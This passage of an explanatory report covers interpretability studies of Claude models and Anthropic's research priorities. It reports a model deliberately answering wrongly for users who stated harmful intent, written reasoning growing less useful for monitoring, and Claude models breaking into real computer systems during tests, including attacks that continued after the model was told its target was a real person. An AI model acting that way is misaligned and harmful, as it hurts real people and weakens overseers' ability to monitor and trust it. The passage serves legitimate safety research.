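Another investigation began when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one conversation, the model switched to Russian after the user mentioned vodka, but the explanations already referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" native language. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original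 language. These examples support the hypothesis more strongly than another reading of the activations would have, because the training data didn't depend on the decoder.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers to users who said they intended harm. Its accuracy on 129 two-option questions fell from 100% to 48.1%. The score was consistent with either guessing or deliberately answering about half the questions wrongly. Inside the model, features for harm and refusal combined to reduce its attention to the correct option. Turning down a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

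This looks more like a reflex than a plan to mislead the user. But a top-down theorist could reply that reducing attention to the correct option is how the model carries out an intention to withhold it. To decide, we would need to know whether the model also withholds the answer in other ways, for example when it has to write the answer out instead of choosing an option.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

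In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its original goal of fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these work together. The team now prioritizes research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and studying models at several levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

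Lindsey gives two reasons that bear directly on reading attitudes. First, models' written reasoning may be becoming a worse guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, investigations of harmful behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

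According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to get, while translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The difficulty of getting a complete account is a setback for the plan to build one from the bottom up for a large model, but it doesn't show that this is impossible. Individual features are still useful for checking what a decoder writes, as the arithmetic case shows.

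Two of the investigations Lindsey cites show why a model's beliefs matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is simulated has made a different mistake from one that knows the company is real and attacks anyway. Anthropic concluded that the models had given too little weight to evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

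Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that it later replayed one scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often. This suggests that thinking the target was fictional wasn't its only reason for attacking, but it might not have believed what the institute told it. A decoder could help distinguish these possibilities if researchers had shown that it could tell disbelief from indifference.
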